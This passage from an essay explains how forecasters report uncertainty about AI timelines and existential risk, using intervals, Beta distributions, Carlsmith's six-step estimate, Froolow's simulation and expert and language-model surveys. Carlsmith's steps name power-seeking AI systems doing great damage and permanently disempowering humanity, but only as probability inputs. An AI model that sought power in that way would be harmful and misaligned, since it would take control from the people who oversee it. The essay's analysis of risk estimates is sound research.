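Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because they give the same summary of the same milestone at the same time. The two 80 percent intervals use the same rule, but Ord's milestone is much more demanding than Lifland's. The expert panel's range looks narrower than either, partly because it covers only 50 percent and leaves out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Erdil's medians of 2045 and 2040 are five years apart, but his view has changed by more than that if "full automation" includes physical work.

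The choice of milestone can change which of two forecasters appears to have shorter timelines. One researcher who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but expert-level AI later.

The gap between two comparable medians also depends on whether it is measured in years or as a ratio. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was about five years away and Lifland's about nine. In April, both moved their medians earlier by a year and a half. The gap was still about four years, but Lifland's wait had grown from 1.8 times Kokotajlo's to about 2.3 times. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) pointed out in August that the two forecasts were moving apart when measured as a ratio. Lifland answered that medians of one day and ten days would have nearly the same practical implications despite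 the large ratio. He didn't think the difference in years was right either, because an extra year matters more when the event is close, so he wanted a measure between the two.

The same reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was by then less than two and a half years away. Kokotajlo therefore gives at least an even chance of such AI by early 2029, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Erdil's 20 percent is for a similar level of ability by nearly the same date. That gap of about 30 percentage points is a fairer measure of their disagreement than the eleven years between their medians of 2029 and 2040, because the medians are for different events, and full automation could come years after AI first matches the best experts.

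## How the choice changes estimates of AI risk

People usually state the risk from AI as one probability, such as a 5 percent chance that it causes human extinction. Some give a range instead, such as "10 to 20 percent". Unlike a range of dates, this range can never contain the outcome, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't.

### What a range around a probability means

For a catastrophe with a 5 percent chance, the smallest set of outcomes that holds at least 90 percent of the probability contains only "it doesn't happen". A range around the 5 percent is therefore a range of probability estimates, not of outcomes. It may show how one person's estimate changes with a model's uncertain inputs, or how much different people's estimates vary.

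Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A range built only from each expert's central estimate would leave out the experts' own uncertainty.

When one person has to place a bet, only the mean of their distribution matters. Suppose a bet wins W if the event happens and loses S if it doesn't. For a given probability p, the expected gain is pW − (1 − p)S, which is a straight line in p. Averaging it over everything the person believes about p gives

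E(p) × W − (1 − E(p)) × S,

where E(p) is the mean. A commenter on Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), an essay that simulates the risk from AI, gives an example. The chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent, and a button pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The mean is 25 percent, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. Someone who averaged the two odds geometrically would get about 9 percent and wrongly decline.

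The spread matters when there is time to learn more before acting. Suppose a £3 million precaution would prevent a £100 million loss that has a 5 percent chance of happening. The precaution is worth buying because the expected loss is £5 million. Now suppose the 5 percent is the average of two equally likely risks, 0.5 percent and 9.5 percent. If a study showed that the risk was 0.5 percent, the buyer could skip the precaution and be £2.5 million better off on average. There is an even chance of that result, so the study is worth up to £1.25 million, whereas it would be worth nothing to a buyer who was certain that the risk was 5 percent.

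This reasoning works only if the spread reflects something that people could find out. The same commenter points out that a 10 percent risk can be split in many ways, such as an even chance of 1 or 19 percent, or a 10 percent chance of 99.1 percent and a 90 percent chance of 0.1 percent. A range is useful if the forecaster explains what separates the low cases from the high ones.

### A distribution piled up near zero

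Many people think the risk is probably small but might not be. A beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, written Beta(1, 19), can describe this belief. Someone would hold it if they began by treating every probability as equally plausible and then saw 18 similar trials pass without a disaster. The density is highest at zero and falls from there, and the probability that the risk is at or below p is

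F(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^19.

The mean is 1/20, or 5 percent, and the median is 3.6 percent. Solving F(p) = 0.05 and F(p) = 0.95 gives the 90 percent equal-tailed interval, 0.3 to 14.6 percent. Because the density peaks at zero, the 90 percent highest-density interval starts at zero and ends at the 90 percent one-sided upper bound, Q(0.90) = 1 − 0.1^(1/19), or 11.4 percent.

| Range | From | To | Probability below / above |
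|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent equal-tailed | 0.3% | 14.6% | 5% / 5% |
| 90 percent highest-density | 0% | 11.4% | 0% / 10% |
| 90 percent highest-density, computed in log-odds | 0.4% | 18.3% | 7.8% / 2.2% |
| 50 percent equal-tailed | 1.5% | 7.0% | 25% / 25% |
| 50 percent highest-density | 0% | 3.6% | 0% / 50% |

The lower ends of these intervals do not show whether the forecaster thinks the risk could be zero. The equal-tailed interval, 0.3 to 14.6 percent, excludes zero by construction, as in the eight-schools example. The highest-density interval, 0 to 11.4 percent, includes zero only because the curve peaks there, and a continuous distribution gives no probability to a risk of exactly zero.

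A forecaster who thinks the catastrophe may be impossible has to put a lump of probability on zero. With a 20 percent lump, and the rest spread as before, the 90 percent equal-tailed interval becomes 0 to 13.6 percent, and its lower end now reflects something the forecaster believes. With a 3 percent lump, the interval would still start above zero, so stating the lump separately is clearer.

The highest-density interval also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, the density peaks at exactly 5 percent instead of zero, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 18.3 percent. Forecasters who discuss small risks often think in odds, so neither scale is the obvious choice.

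### Estimates built from several steps

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems capable and strategic enough to be dangerous | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
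| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is 5.1 percent, and his headline estimate was about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised it to "more than 10 percent", replacing a central estimate with a lower limit.

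Carlsmith also tried optimistic and pessimistic values for the six steps, and the pessimistic ones gave about 40 percent. That figure has no coverage level. Each pessimistic input might, for example, have been a 90th percentile. In that case, if the errors in the six inputs were independent and normal with equal spread on a log scale, the true product would exceed the pessimistic one less than once in a thousand times. If the errors always moved together, the true product would exceed it one time in ten. A reader can't turn the 40 percent into the upper end of an 80 or 90 percent range without knowing how the errors are related.

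The report's reviewers disagreed far more than its headline suggested. David Thorstad put the risk at about one in five million. Another reviewer, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the chance was at least 5 percent but thought that figure was much too low. Two people can therefore both endorse "at least 5 percent" even if one thinks the risk is small and the other expects a catastrophe.

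With a spread this wide, the method of averaging can determine the headline estimate. Suppose three reviewers give probabilities of 50 percent, 5 percent and one in five million. Their mean is 18 percent, and it barely changes if the sceptic says one in a thousand instead. But the geometric mean of their odds, converted to a probability, rises from 0.2 to 3.6 percent. There is some evidence that geometric averaging works well for pooling forecasts, but here the result depends heavily on exactly how small the sceptic's probability is, which is very hard to judge.

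Froolow, a health economist, used Carlsmith's approach to produce a full distribution. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate each step, assuming that advanced AI would be invented. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each time drawing one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers. About half the simulated risks were below 3 percent, but 7.6 percent were above 35 percent.

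Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of the odds. The ordinary mean, the figure to use for betting, was 9.65 percent. An equal-tailed 90 percent range would have ended at about 50 percent, because about 5 percent of the simulations gave higher values. If the density falls steadily from zero, a highest-density 90 percent range would have ended below 35 percent.

The random mixing also lowered the mean. Suppose one person gives each of three steps a 20 percent chance and another gives each 90 percent. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.8 and 72.9 percent, which average 37 percent. Drawing each step from either person at random gives an average of 17 percent, because most simulations combine an optimist's answer with a pessimist's. When Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose to 17.3 percent, while the geometric figure rose only to 2.3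 percent. He acknowledged that the method works poorly when answers are related, but argued that the shape of the distribution matters more than any average.

### Surveys of experts, forecasters and language models

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, one group of 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Very different groups have since answered the same question or a close variant. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers an audience at Harvard gave before a public event. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered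 a version that covered only the period up to 2100.

| Group | Median | Mean | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | Middle half spans 19 points |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 25% | 34% | Middle half from 14% to 50% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | 40–60% | 50.5% | Not given here |
| Language models, November 2026 | 10.0% | Not given here | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

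The headline figure for the researchers is usually the median, 5 percent. The middle half of their answers spans 19 points and includes 5 percent, so its upper end must be between 19 and 24 percent. But about half of the researchers answered between 0 and 5 percent, so the shortest range containing half the answers is at most 5 points wide. "Half of researchers say 5 percent or less" and "half say between roughly 1 and 20 percent" can both describe the same survey, but the first sounds far more reassuring.

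A third option is to count the people above a threshold. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of the researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10 percent or more. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. This puts the group's 25th percentile above 10 percent but doesn't give its median.

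Differences of a few percentage points are also hard to interpret because answers can vary with a question's wording. Grace and colleagues asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI. This can't be more likely than AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, yet the median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question.

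The newer groups are not representative of experts. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk already think it deserves their attention, and the Harvard audience chose to attend an event on the subject. The language models' estimates are much closer together than people's. The middle 90 percent of their estimates spans 12 points, less than the middle half of the researchers' estimates. That range is close to symmetric around the median, so a highest-density range would probably look similar. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10 percent is right.

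The medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, don't show how widely the forecasts varied. The median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, and 3 percent among AI experts. A later analysis pooled the two groups and put the 5th percentile at about one in a million and the 95th at 37 percent. It left out seven people who answered exactly zero. If the pool was the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts who answered, those seven make up 6 percent of it, and including them would move the 5th percentile to zero.

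The organisers also tested how much the answer format matters. Members of the public who gave percentages had a median of 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100. When the organisers asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to one in 30 million. No choice of interval could make up for a difference that large. A later study found no meaningful relationship among the experts between accuracy on near-term questions and estimates of long-term risk, so short-term accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe.

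### Statements that give only one limit

A well-known recent statement about AI risk gives only a lower limit. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He gave a deadline and a specific outcome, which many such statements lack, but ">10%" could mean 11 percent or 60 percent. If the danger were the same every year, 11 percent over the decade would be just over 1 percent a year, and 60 percent would be nearly 9 percent a year.

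ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he also called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried that AI might soon improve itself. His estimate therefore depends on what developers build next, and a constant yearly risk would misrepresent it. A reader would learn more from a central estimate and the probability he gives to AI soon improving itself.

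The phrase "more than 10 percent" doesn't show how confident the speaker is. A forecaster with the Beta(1, 19) distribution gives a 13.5 percent chance that the risk exceeds 10 percent. A careless headline writer could shorten this to "risk may exceed 10 percent", although the same forecaster would bet as if the risk were 5 percent, the mean of the distribution.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects other statements that readers could mistake for estimates of the same thing. Elon Musk gave an upper figure of 20 percent for the risk. Geoffrey Hinton gave a range of 10 to 20 percent for extinction. Dario Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Hinton at about 50 percent, well above the range in Axios. Its other named estimates run from 0 percent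 for Yann LeCun to almost 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. These figures share no definition or deadline, so they do not form a distribution that could give a meaningful interval.

### Whether to publish an upper bound

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions. On this view, a forecaster who reports only a low median serves readers poorly. In the Beta example, someone who used the median of 3.6 percent would reject a precaution that costs 4 percent of the possible loss, although it is worth buying at the mean of 5 percent.

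This is a good argument for reporting the mean, which already gives the high-risk cases their proper weight. Using the upper end of the range would count them too heavily. A more concentrated distribution, Beta(10, 190), also has a mean of 5 percent, but its 95th percentile is 7.8 percent rather than 14.6 percent. Forecasters with these two distributions should accept the same bets, but the less certain one would publish an upper bound almost twice as high. The earlier rule for choosing a quantile from a cost ratio doesn't apply here, because it is for choosing a date or an amount, and this buyer faces a yes-or-no choice.

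Readers may also take a high figure more literally than the speaker meant it. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent risk can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as fear marketing before Anthropic's planned share sale. That accusation has no bearing on whether the estimate is right, but it is harder to answer when the estimate's limits are vague, because critics have no definite claim to check.

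AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a more serious objection. It accepts such forecasts as an academic exercise, but argues that governments should not impose burdensome restrictions, such as limits on openly released models, based on speculative numbers that reasonable people can reject. The tournament's results support part of this objection, since changing the answer format changed the public's median estimate by a factor of more than a million. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much precaution to take, and doing nothing is reasonable only if the risk is small enough.

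An upper bound makes the most sense as a standard of proof. A regulator could require a developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system's risk is below 1 percent. Under Beta(1, 19) the developer would fail, because the 95th percentile is 14.6 percent. Uncertainty would count against the developer, who would have a reason to pay for more testing. The regulator could block release on this basis without claiming that the risk is 14.6 percent.

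Other readers often benefit more from knowing what would make the risk high or low. In one round of its expert panel, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for many of the forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12 percent risk if progress is fast, 1.5 percent if it is slow, and a one-in-three chance of fast progress. The overall risk is 5 percent, the same as in the Beta example, but a reader who later sees which scenario is unfolding will know whether to raise or lower that estimate.
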